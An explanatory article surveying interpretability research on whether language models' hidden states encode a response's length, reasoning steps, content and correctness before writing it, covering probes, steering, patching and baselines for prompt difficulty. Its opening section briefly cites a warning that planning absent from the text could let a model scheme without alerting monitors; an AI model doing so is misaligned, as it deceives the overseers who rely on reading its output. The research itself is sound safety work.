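# How language models represent the length, structure and content of a response before writing it

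## What it means for a model to represent a response it has not written

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This procedure does not require a model to determine in advance how long a response will be or where it will end. Yet researchers can use the numbers a model computes while reading a question to predict roughly how many tokens and reasoning steps the response will contain, what it will be about, and sometimes which answer it will give. This research is part of interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained models.

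A company that serves a model to many users can schedule its computers better if it knows which responses will be long. Knowing what a model has planned also matters for safety. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a model has committed to a course of action before it writes anything, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) warns that planning which never appears in the text could let a model scheme without alerting its monitors.

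Almost all of the evidence comes from models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of the leading commercial systems, so how far the findings apply to them is mostly a guess.

### From prompt to response

A model splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 64. At each layer, the model mixes in information from earlier positions and adds the result to the existing vector. Researchers call the vector at one position and layer a hidden state. They call the running sum that passes from layer to layer the residual stream. A hidden state cannot depend on later tokens.

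From the last layer's hidden state at the last position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, write the step as

$$y_{t+1} = \arg\max f_{\text{out}}\left(H^{L}_{x \circ y_{1:t}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{1:t}$ the response so far, $H^{L}$ the hidden state in the last of $L$ layers and $f_{\text{out}}$ the map from that state to a score for each token. Taking the single most probable token every time, as the formula does, is greedy decoding, and in principle it gives the same response to the same prompt on every run. The alternative is sampling: the program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so ten runs can give ten different responses.

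A response ends when the model picks the end-of-sequence token, a special vocabulary item that is available at every step. So nobody sets the length beforehand. In a 200-token response, the model could have stopped before any of the 200 tokens.

Models often do better on hard problems if they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write a long chain of thought, close it with an end-of-thinking token and then answer. These chains can run to more than 10,000 characters, as they did for the Qwen3 models examined in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

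Responses are surprisingly regular for text produced in this piecemeal way. Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten responses to each problem in a set of grade-school maths questions from Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. On average, a response's length differed from the median for its own problem by 30 to 35 tokens, and from the median for the whole set by about 59. Responses also have an overall structure. A story reaches an ending, and an essay stays on topic for paragraphs.

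A language model is trained to predict the next token of existing text, with a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it is puzzling that its hidden states also help with later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) offers two explanations. Training may teach the model to compute information for later use ("pre-caching"), or the information that helps with the next token may happen to help with later ones as well ("breadcrumbs").

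Xu and colleagues describe a further difficulty, which concerns reasoning. Several studies report that early hidden states already predict the final answer, which would make the written steps seem redundant. According to theoretical work, however, models of this kind cannot do certain multi-step computations in one pass and need the written steps to complete them. Both can be true only if the early states contain less than a worked-out solution.

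### Reading hidden states and changing them

A response attribute is a property of the whole response, such as its token count, its topic or its final answer. To test whether hidden states carry information about an attribute, researchers let a model write a few thousand responses, store the hidden states, and record the attribute for each response. Without changing the model, they then train a probe, a small separate predictor that predicts the attribute from a hidden state. The simplest kind is a linear probe, a single weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ of the numbers in the hidden state $h$. Researchers then measure how well the probe predicts the attribute on prompts that were not used to train it.

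Merzouk and colleagues explain their probes with a toy example. The question is "How old is the son?", and the answer has four tokens followed by the end-of-sequence token, so the total length $T$ is 5. After $t$ answer tokens, the number remaining is $r_t = T - t$, so four tokens remain after the first, then three, two and one.

| | After token 1 | After token 2 | After token 3 | After token 4 | Mean absolute error |
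|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True remaining count | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| One estimate before the answer, then a countdown | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5.0 |
| A new estimate at every token | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |

The countdown starts from the estimate of a probe on the pre-generation state, which is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before any response token exists. This estimate is five tokens too long, and the countdown stays five tokens too long because it isn't updated during the answer. The other probe uses the new hidden state at each token. Its estimates fluctuate, and even rise from 3 to 4, but they are more accurate. Mean absolute error is the average difference between the estimated and actual values, in tokens, ignoring whether the estimate is too high or too low.

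A probe only reads a hidden state, so to learn whether that state affects the output, researchers have to change it while the model writes. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the hidden states. For instance, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tries to push the next line of a verse towards a rhyme with "pain". It takes the average hidden state over lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracts the average over lines that rhyme with "sick", which gives a difference-in-means vector. It then multiplies this vector by 1.5 and adds it at a single token. Another method, activation patching, replaces a hidden state with the one that the model computed for a different prompt.

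### Decodable, specific, used

Three claims need separate evidence, though people may make them all at once when a probe succeeds. The first is that the attribute can be decoded from the hidden state. The second is that the decoded information concerns this particular response and not only the prompt. The third is that the model's later computation uses that information.

Decodability is the easiest to establish. It requires a probe to beat chance, or the best constant guess, on new prompts. In the maths example above, always guessing the median length misses by about 59 tokens on average, while Merzouk and colleagues' linear probe on the pre-generation state misses by 42, so length is roughly decodable.

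The pre-generation state depends only on the prompt, so it can't contain information specific to one sampled response. Ten responses sampled for the same problem all start from the same state, and no probe on that state can predict which of the ten the model will produce. At best, a probe can estimate a typical length, and it will still miss by the 30 to 35 tokens that separate responses to the same problem. Only later hidden states, after the responses begin to differ, could distinguish one sampled response from another.

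Greedy decoding hides this difficulty because it produces one response per prompt, so any fact about the response is also a fact about the prompt. A probe may succeed just by detecting that a problem is hard and so likely to get a long answer, which could be guessed from the question alone. A fair test therefore compares the probe with a question-only baseline, a predictor given the prompt but no part of the response. Dong and colleagues used greedy responses, and suggest extending their method by averaging over several samples or predicting a whole distribution.

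The claim of use is harder to establish than either of the other two claims. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task takes no planning. They also tested a real case. Dong and colleagues had asked models to continue a children's story with a sentence introducing a new animal, and had trained probes to predict the animal from the pre-generation state. Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment on Llama-3-8B and got similar accuracy. They then paired prompts that led to different animals and, at the last token of the first prompt, replaced the hidden states at every layer with those from the second prompt.

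If the model relied on animal information stored at that token, the second prompt's animal should have appeared. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested, and the original animal usually remained. The models still had access to the rest of the first prompt, so they could presumably determine the animal from the story when they reached it. Llama-3-8B, the only model also tested in the original study, responded more than the others. The result is strong evidence against a choice of animal being stored at that token, but it does not rule out a choice stored across several positions.

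Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found the same gap with rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the next line's rhyme word. But when they replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in 63% of lines at the most effective layer. The patch had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept drawing on the last word of the first line, where patching did work. A null result at one token therefore doesn't show that the model fails to use the information elsewhere.

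Steering alone does not show that a model uses a representation either. Merzouk and colleagues could lengthen or shorten responses by adding their probe's direction to the hidden states, which shows that the direction can control length. They do not claim that the model uses the length estimate. To show that the model depends on it in ordinary operation, they write, researchers would have to patch or remove the natural activity along that direction.

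### What researchers call planning

Dong and colleagues count any non-trivial prediction by a probe as "response planning", provided the predicted attribute concerns the whole response, so that the first token alone cannot determine it. They leave to later work whether the representations influence what the model writes. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) also define planning by decodability in *PARASCOPES*. Under their "Planning Decodability Hypothesis", planning at some scale, such as the paragraph, exists if information about content at that scale is decodable before the model generates it.

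This definition is attractive because people can test it without first agreeing on a mechanism. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complex probe may infer a nonexistent plan from correlations, and that a probe's failure does not prove there is no plan. Xu and colleagues also measure planning by what probes can extract, but conclude that models plan only a short way ahead.

Hanna and Ameisen object that a model can represent a goal without working out the steps towards it, which is what planning means. They set two conditions for planning. The representation must cause the model to output the planned word or concept later (forward planning), and it must cause the model to write a lead-up that fits that word or concept (backward planning). For example, a model that represents "accountant" when given "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" rather than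 "a". A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may well represent Austin early, and deleting that representation may change the answer, but this isn't backward planning because the model would probably have written "is" anyway.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) turn a similar idea into a procedure. They look for an internal feature that points to a future word and suppress it early. They call it planning only if the very next token changes, at least one token between that token and the future word changes, and the future word disappears. If the feature matters only just before the future word, they call it improvisation. Both definitions are based on the best-known case of lookahead, in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhyming couplets, chose a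 rhyme word before writing the line.

Stricter definitions have not brought agreement. Maar and colleagues likewise require a forward and a backward effect, and they report planning across 23 open-weight models from 1 billion parameters up, including Qwen3 models. Hanna and Ameisen, who also had Qwen3 models complete couplets, conclude that even the large ones seldom plan far ahead. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies test for planning. Maar and colleagues hide the first line, delete the last word of the second and check whether the model restores a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen use a considerably stricter test, tracing the internal features that lead to particular words.

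These stricter tests are also hard to apply to whole responses because they were designed for words and concepts. A length of 200 tokens is neither, and it is hard to say what text would fittingly lead up to it. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their length results because, they argue, nothing in those results shows that the model uses its estimate.

Ma and Rui avoid much of the dispute by using separate terms, "planning-compatible representations" for what probes detect and "causally active planning sites" for what patching confirms. The same distinction applies to attributes other than words. *Forward-looking information* is anything about unwritten text that someone can decode from a hidden state, whether or not the model uses it, and its *horizon* is how many tokens or reasoning steps ahead it reaches. A *response plan* is forward-looking information that the model uses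 in its later computation. What Dong and colleagues call response planning is forward-looking information by this definition. Merzouk and colleagues' length estimate is too, and it would count as a response plan only if someone showed that a model relies on it.

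## Training a probe to predict a property of the whole response

Dong and colleagues trained probes for six response attributes in eight models, so their experiments are a good guide to the procedure. Let $g$ be a rule that turns a finished response $y$ into a label, for instance by counting its tokens. The probe $h_\theta$ has to predict that label from the pre-generation state at some layer $l$:

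$$h_\theta(H^l_x) \approx g(y)$$

Fitting the probe is easy. The main difficulties are choosing $g$ and collecting examples on which the probe can't succeed for an uninteresting reason.

### Choosing an attribute

The model computes its first response token from the pre-generation state, so an attribute is a poor test if that token reveals it. Dong and colleagues describe a model that must answer yes or no in the language of the question, French or English. A probe could tell "oui" and "non" from "yes" and "no" just by detecting the language. They therefore chose attributes that appear later in the response and wrote prompts to delay them. In the multiple-choice task, for example, the model had to explain its reasoning before naming an option.

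| Attribute | The model's task | Label | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Follow a general instruction | Number of tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | Number of steps | GSM8K, MATH |
| Story character | Add a sentence that introduces a new animal | One of four animals | TinyStories, ROCStories |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose an option | One of five options | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
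| Answer correctness | Analyse a hard question, then choose an option | Right or wrong | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a claim, then support it or express doubt | Whether the verdict fits the facts | CREAK, FEVER |

The researchers group the attributes into three types: structure (length and steps), content (the animal and the chosen option) and behaviour (the last two). They call answer correctness "answer confidence", but the label records only whether the model chose the right option, not how sure it was. Labelling either behaviour attribute requires an answer key as well as the response. A probe that predicts errors may therefore be detecting hard questions.

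Some of these attributes appear early in the response. In one sample response, "As Dependable was cruising down the highway, a chatty parrot", the animal is the tenth word. In a sample multiple-choice response, the one-sentence explanation names "a populated area" before the model picks the option "populated areas". A successful probe for these attributes may therefore be predicting only a clause or a sentence ahead, whereas the length task covers responses of up to 1,000 tokens.

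### Collecting and labelling responses

For each prompt, Dong and colleagues stored the pre-generation state at every layer, let the model write a greedy response and computed the label. They did this for four instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, and for the four base models they were built from, which are trained only to continue text. A base model may not treat a question on its own as a request, so its prompts included a few worked examples, each ending with a written end marker.

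They then discarded many of the responses:

- any response that was shorter than 8 tokens, and in the length task any that was incomplete or longer than 1,000;
- solutions with more than eight steps;
- stories with no animal, with several animals, or with an animal in the first two words;
- multiple-choice responses that named no option or more than one, or that opened with the answer.

For the story task, they kept only the four animals that each model mentioned most often, and they balanced the classes in all four classification tasks. If the classes were unbalanced and a model got 80% of questions right, a probe could reach 80% accuracy by always predicting "right", without using the hidden state. With equal classes, always guessing the same class gives 25% accuracy on the four animals, 20% on the five options and 50% on the behaviour attributes.

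However, balancing and filtering mean that the scores are for an artificial population. A probe that separates four common animals might do badly on the full range of things a model could put in a story. Most of the filters also depend on the finished response, so someone using the probe on a live prompt, before the response exists, couldn't apply them.

To get more examples, the researchers also cut responses off at random points several tokens before the revealing information, ran the shortened text through the model and stored the hidden state at the cut. They put each shortened response in the same part of the data as its original, which keeps near-copies of training examples out of the test set. But they do not state whether the test scores cover only pre-generation states. If the test set included shortened responses, the scores mix predictions made before writing with predictions made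 partway through, which are probably easier. Researchers making a claim about the pre-generation state should report its score separately.

Another decision is whether to label one greedy response per prompt or several sampled ones. Greedy decoding is cheap, and Dong and colleagues treat its output as a stand-in for the average of many samples. It may be a poor stand-in, since taking the most probable token at each step doesn't guarantee the most probable response, let alone one of average length. Their proposed alternative is to sample $K$ responses, perhaps ten, and train the probe on the mean label:

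$$\bar g(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g\left(y^{(k)}\right)$$

Averaging over $K$ sampled responses works for length and step counts, but requires $K$ times as much generation. It doesn't work for a property such as the choice of animal, because rabbit and owl have no average. The probe would instead have to predict a distribution, such as 60% rabbit and 40% owl, which the researchers leave to future work.

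### Fitting and selecting the probe

Dong and colleagues used 60% of the examples for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Their probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer:

$$h_\theta(H) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 H + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns the hidden state into a list of numbers whose length is the probe's width. ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero, which makes the probe nonlinear, and $W_2$ combines the results into a prediction. For length and steps, the probe outputs a single number, and training minimises the squared error. For the other attributes, it outputs one probability per class, and training uses cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low probability on the correct class. Training took 400 passes through the data.

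A linear probe would have been simpler, but it can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. When it succeeds, the information must be readily available in the hidden state, and the probe's weights give a direction that researchers can use in steering experiments. A nonlinear probe detects more but may compute part of the answer itself. For example, if the hidden state separately records that the user wants a list and that the topic is broad, a wide nonlinear probe could combine the two into a length estimate that the model never computed.

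The researchers tested eleven probe widths, doubling from 1 to 1,024, to see how wide the probe needed to be. Accuracy levelled off at a width of about 8 for behaviour attributes, 16 for structure attributes and 32 for content attributes, and the largest probes sometimes overfitted. Small probes are evidently enough, which makes it less likely that the probe is doing a complex calculation itself. Dong and colleagues also conclude from these widths that content is the most complex to represent. That is less certain, because the content tasks have four or five classes and the behaviour tasks only two, and a narrow probe has only a few numbers with which to distinguish the classes. The results also don't show how accurate a strictly linear probe would have been.

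The researchers searched over both layers and widths, which gives 352 combinations for a model with 32 layers. They report test scores "for the best hyperparameters", averaged over three random seeds, but do not say whether they chose those hyperparameters using the validation data or the test data. They probably used the validation data, since that is its purpose. If they used the test data, the reported scores are somewhat too high, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

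If 352 probes were equally good and had independent errors, the best would beat the typical one by roughly three standard errors on average, by chance. Real probes are tested on the same prompts and tend to make the same mistakes, so the true advantage would be smaller. Luck could not produce the strong correlations that the researchers found for length, but it could easily produce a gap of 0.02 between two models. The code is public, so other researchers could select probes on the validation data and check whether the scores change.

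### How accurate the probes are

For length and steps, the main measure is the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true values. It is 1 if the orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Dong and colleagues trained the length probes on UltraChat and the step probes on GSM8K, and tested each kind on the same dataset and on a new one. The table gives the correlations they report.

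| Model | Length, UltraChat | Length, AlpacaEval (new) | Steps, GSM8K | Steps, MATH (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-7B, tuned | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-7B, base | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
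| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Probes predict response length well for tuned models. For tuned Qwen2-7B, the Kendall correlation between predicted and actual length is 0.66, which means that, given two random UltraChat prompts, the probe correctly predicts which will get the longer response about 83% of the time.

Length is much harder to predict in base models. Dong and colleagues conclude that models need fine-tuning to develop representations of structure. This may be right, since fine-tuning gives a model a consistent style of response, but the comparison is confounded. The base models had different prompts, and the plots of their results extend only to 400 or 500 tokens, compared with 800 to 1,000 for the tuned models. A narrower range of lengths tends to lower a correlation even if the probe's typical error stays the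 same.

The step-count results don't fit the researchers' claim that tuned models show stronger correlations. On GSM8K, the base version of Qwen2-7B scores slightly higher than the tuned one. On MATH, the base models equal or beat their tuned versions in all four pairs.

Every score falls when the probes are tested on a new dataset, but they remain accurate enough to show that they did not merely memorise features of one dataset. Their predictions can still be far from the true values, even when the order is partly right. When the step probe for tuned Llama-2-7B is tested on MATH, its Spearman correlation is 0.47, but its Pearson correlation, which measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line, is only 0.12. This could matter less for a system that only has to put short jobs first than for one that has to reserve the right amount of memory. Transfer to a new dataset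 also does not rule out the possibility that the probe detects only the difficulty of the problem.

The measure for the remaining four attributes is the F1 score, which combines how often the probe is right when it predicts a class with what share of that class's members it finds. Because the classes are balanced, F1 is close to accuracy here. Probes beat random guessing on all four attributes in both base and tuned models, and still did so on new datasets. This shows that the attributes can be decoded, but beating a 20% or 25% baseline is not a demanding standard.

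### Which layers and which models

The best layer to probe depends on the attribute. Length and step count are hard to decode in the early layers, easiest in the middle ones and somewhat harder again near the end. The animal and the multiple-choice option are easiest to decode in the later layers, appearing suddenly in some models and gradually in others. The behaviour attributes are about equally easy to decode in all but the first few layers. Probing only the last layer would therefore underestimate how much a model represents about length, and probing only the middle layers might miss some content. Searching every layer avoids both problems but makes it more important to select the layer carefully on validation data.

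Dong and colleagues argue that this gradual build-up is a sign of learned computation rather than simple statistical correlation. The argument is weak. The last token of the prompt is normally the same for every example in a task, because chat templates and the researchers' base-model prompts end in a fixed way. Its vector therefore starts out the same in every example, and the layers have to bring in everything else from earlier positions. A probe for the question's topic would also improve after the first layers, even though representing the topic requires no planning.

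To study the effect of model size, the researchers compared ten tuned models from four families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on response length and story character. Larger models gave better predictions within each family, but a larger model from one family did not reliably beat a smaller one from another. The researchers left out the behaviour attributes because large models gave too few wrong answers to balance the classes.

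Part of the improvement may come from larger models having longer hidden-state vectors and more layers, which give the probe more inputs and the search more combinations to try. Hanna and Ameisen, who use a stricter definition of planning, also found that planning ability rose with size in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

### Accuracy while the model writes

Dong and colleagues also divided each response into equal segments and, at each division, applied the probes they had already trained for two attributes, story character and answer correctness. For story character, they stopped at the token before the animal's name. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model first represents an overview of the response, then mainly the next few words, and finally the overall aim again as the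 context accumulates.

The dip could also come from the probes. They were trained on pre-generation states and on states several tokens before the revealing information, so hidden states from the middle of a response may have been the least like their training data. Those states might still contain the information in a form that these probes cannot read. Training a new probe at each position would show whether they do. The rise at the end doesn't require a plan, because few animals fit a sentence that already mentions a branch and feathers. A pattern found in two tasks with fairly short responses also may not hold for long reasoning, where Xu and colleagues found that forward-looking information extends only a short way ahead.

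### Asking the model instead

If a hidden state contains an estimate of the response's length, the model might be able to report it. Dong and colleagues tested this by asking models, in a separate run, to estimate how many tokens their answer would take. They first gave base models a few examples with the correct lengths. They then compared the estimates with the lengths of the greedy responses, and ran a similar test for the animal in the story task.

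The models did badly on both tasks. For length, the base models' estimates barely correlated with the actual lengths, and most tuned models were only slightly better. The weakest correlations Dong and colleagues report are −0.03 and −0.04. The probes were far more accurate on both tasks. The researchers conclude that models encode more about their future responses than they can explicitly access.

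Asking these models to estimate the length of a response is no substitute for using a probe, but it is harder to say whether the gap shows a lack of self-knowledge. The probe was trained on many responses from the same model with their exact lengths, while the model was given a few examples at most. Asking for an estimate also changes the prompt, so the model's hidden state was different from the one the probe read. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the model to state its estimate, using the same training examples as the probe. It would also include a baseline that predicts length from the question alone. If this baseline did as well as the probe, the models' poor estimates would not be evidence of a hidden plan that they fail to report.

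## Checking that a probe reads more than the prompt's difficulty

Hard problems tend to produce longer solutions, more steps and more wrong answers, so a probe that detects only difficulty can predict length, step count and correctness. Dong and colleagues reported no question-only baseline, so we can't tell from their scores how much the probes detected beyond the difficulty or topic of the prompt.

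Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the response, so a strong enough predictor could recover every attribute of the response from the prompt, for example by running a copy of the model. Under sampling, it could recover only probabilities, such as a 70% chance of a correct answer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes a similar point about hidden states. If the vectors preserve all of the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A probe's success is more informative when the probe is simple and a comparable predictor working from the text fails, because the model has then presumably done some of the computation needed to predict the attribute.

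### What a pooled score hides

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows why the usual score for these probes, AUROC, can't separate information about the problem from information about a particular attempt. AUROC here is the probability that a predictor ranks a random correct response above a random incorrect one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Consider every pair that consists of one correct and one incorrect response. In some pairs, both responses answer the same problem, and in the rest they answer different problems. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of pairs that share a problem. The AUROC is an average over all the pairs, so it equals the weighted average of the two groups:

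$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, the within-problem AUROC is 0.5 and the between-problem AUROC is 0.9. The pooled score is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86, which is high even though the probe is no better than chance at telling a correct attempt at a problem from an incorrect one.

The value of $\lambda$ depends on how many responses each problem has. If problem $c$ has $s_c$ correct and $f_c$ incorrect responses, then

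$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_c s_c f_c}{\left(\sum_c s_c\right)\left(\sum_c f_c\right)}$$

With one response per problem, for each problem either $s_c$ or $f_c$ is zero, so $\lambda$ is zero and the pooled score consists entirely of comparisons between problems. Even a high score is therefore not enough by itself to establish that the probe detects anything about the attempt.

Sampling more responses has limited benefit if researchers still report only the pooled score. For example, a model might answer ten problems ten times each, getting nine out of ten right on each of five easy problems and one out of ten right on each of five hard ones. That makes 2,500 pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, of which only 90 share a problem, so $\lambda$ is 0.036. A predictor that labels each problem "easy" or "hard" and ignores the responses gets a pooled AUROC of 0.90. If it could also rank the attempts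 at each problem perfectly, its score would rise only to about 0.92. Researchers have to report the within-problem score separately to see the difference.

This test can't show whether a pre-generation probe reads more than the prompt's difficulty. All responses to a problem start from the same state, so the probe gives them all the same score and its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. At most, we can show that such a probe predicts the typical outcome better than other predictors that use the question.

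### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut tested how well difficulty alone predicts whether a response is correct, using a public collection of 192,315 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems. The prediction for each response was the share of the other responses to the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other response. This proxy uses neither the question nor the response's reasoning, but its AUROC was 0.873, within the 0.79 to 0.95 range of the published probes that Bulut cites. The same method gave an AUROC of 0.917 on 64 graduate-level science questions, each with 256 responses from Llama-3.3-70B.

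The proxy depends on knowing how other attempts turned out, so nobody could use it on a new question. It shows that difficulty alone can produce scores in the published range, but the published probes may still detect more than difficulty.

Bulut tested that more directly by reconstructing an experiment from David (2025). That paper, *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, used one response per problem and reported an AUROC of 0.84 after four response tokens. The reconstruction used a public set of 128 problems with 256 responses each from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The set contained only text, so Bulut ran it through a compressed copy of the model to obtain hidden states. The compressed model's top choice matched the next token in the text about 91% of the time.

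| Response tokens written | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The pooled column covers eight responses to each problem. The within-problem column covers all responses to the 22 problems that had a sufficient mix of right and wrong answers, and these problems account for 94% of the failures. At the fourth token, the probe matches David's result when all problems are pooled but is at chance within problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.466 to 0.527. The pooled score also falls quickly as the model writes. Bulut attributes this to the latest hidden states reflecting the prompt at first, then doing so less. The model can still attend to the prompt's positions, so it hasn't necessarily lost the information.

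A probe trained on pooled data might miss attempt-specific information because difficulty is much easier to learn. After seeing the main results, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on what remained. It was still at chance at the fourth token, and its best score at any position was 0.556, at token 32. Separate probes for each problem did much better on three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at the fourth token, but these three problems had only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the wrong responses were four to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without much reasoning. So the early states contain some information about the attempt, but very little on most problems.

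Bulut also ran a pre-registered test, fixing the method and the criterion for success before seeing the results. The test used MATH problems and two small models, Google's Gemma-4 E4B and Mistral's Ministral-3 3B. The baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five statistics of its text and which model was answering. Bulut then added fifteen summaries of the first 512 response tokens, such as how uncertain the model was about each token and how much its hidden state changed. On the held-out problems, the AUROC rose by 0.026, with a 95% interval from −0.054 to +0.167.

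That interval comes from only 33 responses and, as Bulut acknowledges, is too wide to rule out a moderate benefit. The fifteen summaries are also a crude substitute for the full hidden states. The within-problem result is much stronger evidence, though it concerns one model and one subject. Bulut also notes that the models were small and compressed, and that larger models or other domains may behave differently.

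The result also doesn't contradict findings from probes that read a hidden state just after the model has stated an intermediate answer, although Bulut predicts that their advantage would shrink under the same controls. Difficulty estimates are still useful for deciding which model should handle a question. All of this evidence is about correctness. The decomposition applies to any yes-or-no attribute, but how much a probe for topic or format depends on the prompt has to be measured separately for each.

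### Signals that are already in the text

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a signal that separates correct from incorrect responses to the same problem. Kirin sampled four responses to each logic question from Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe was trained to predict whether a response would be correct from the hidden states for the prompt and the first 48 response tokens, excluding responses that had already stated an answer by then. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens.

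Much of that advantage could be due to difficulty. On 1,164 new questions, adding the hidden states to a baseline that used only those token probabilities raised its AUROC by 0.153. When Kirin also gave the baseline six facts about the question, including the length of the proof it required, the gain fell to 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. But difficulty cannot explain why the probe ranked the correct response higher in 74% of Kirin's 73 held-out pairs, since each pair contained a correct and an incorrect response to the same question.

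The wording of the text might explain the probe's result, since a simple classifier using word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens also scored 75%. The probe also succeeded mainly on pairs in which the wrong response stated its answer sooner, so it may have been detecting responses that would soon state an answer. This resembles the short failures in Bulut's data. Kirin's within-question results on GSM8K and on a related version of the model were 53% and 57%, neither distinguishable from chance.

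A baseline for a mid-response probe should therefore include the response so far as well as the question. Otherwise, the probe may get credit for information that any reader could have found in the text. In the worst case, the text already contains the answer. Kirin's earlier tests read everything before the "FINAL ANSWER" line, and an audit of one set of questions found that 56% of the usable responses had stated the correct conclusion by then.

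### Baselines from the text

The simplest text baselines use the prompt's length or its word frequencies. TF-IDF, a common word-frequency method, gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared both baselines with linear probes on pre-generation states. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B under greedy decoding, the probe's average AUROC over three maths datasets was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for length. The probes also predicted a model's failures better than human difficulty ratings did, so the states evidently contain information about what is hard for that model.

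The linear probe doesn't always outperform baselines that use only the prompt's text. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general-purpose model, prompt length predicted greedy success on maths better than the probe did, at 0.73 against 0.68. On coding problems, TF-IDF slightly outperformed the probe for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, at 0.83 against 0.81.

TF-IDF is also a fairly weak baseline, because it counts words without understanding the question. On Kirin's first set of questions, a TF-IDF classifier that read the prompt and 48 response tokens reached 0.641. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same text, reached 0.770, about the same as the probe. Another fine-tuned language model reached only 0.552, so one classifier's low score doesn't prove that the text lacks the information.

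Handmade text features can predict almost as well as a probe. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) predicted whether completed reasoning by 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models had led to a correct answer. Their text baseline used eleven features, such as how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were. It scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, while the probe scored 0.81 for both. They had decided beforehand that the probe must beat the baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and neither margin was that large. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved the prediction, so the probe wasn't entirely redundant.

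### Removing a known confound

Instead of comparing a probe with prompt length, researchers can remove prompt length from the hidden states and see whether the probe still works. For each number $h_d$ in the hidden state, they fit a straight line that predicts it from the number of prompt tokens $n$. They then keep only the part that the line doesn't explain:

$$\tilde h_d = h_d - (\hat a_d + \hat b_d n)$$

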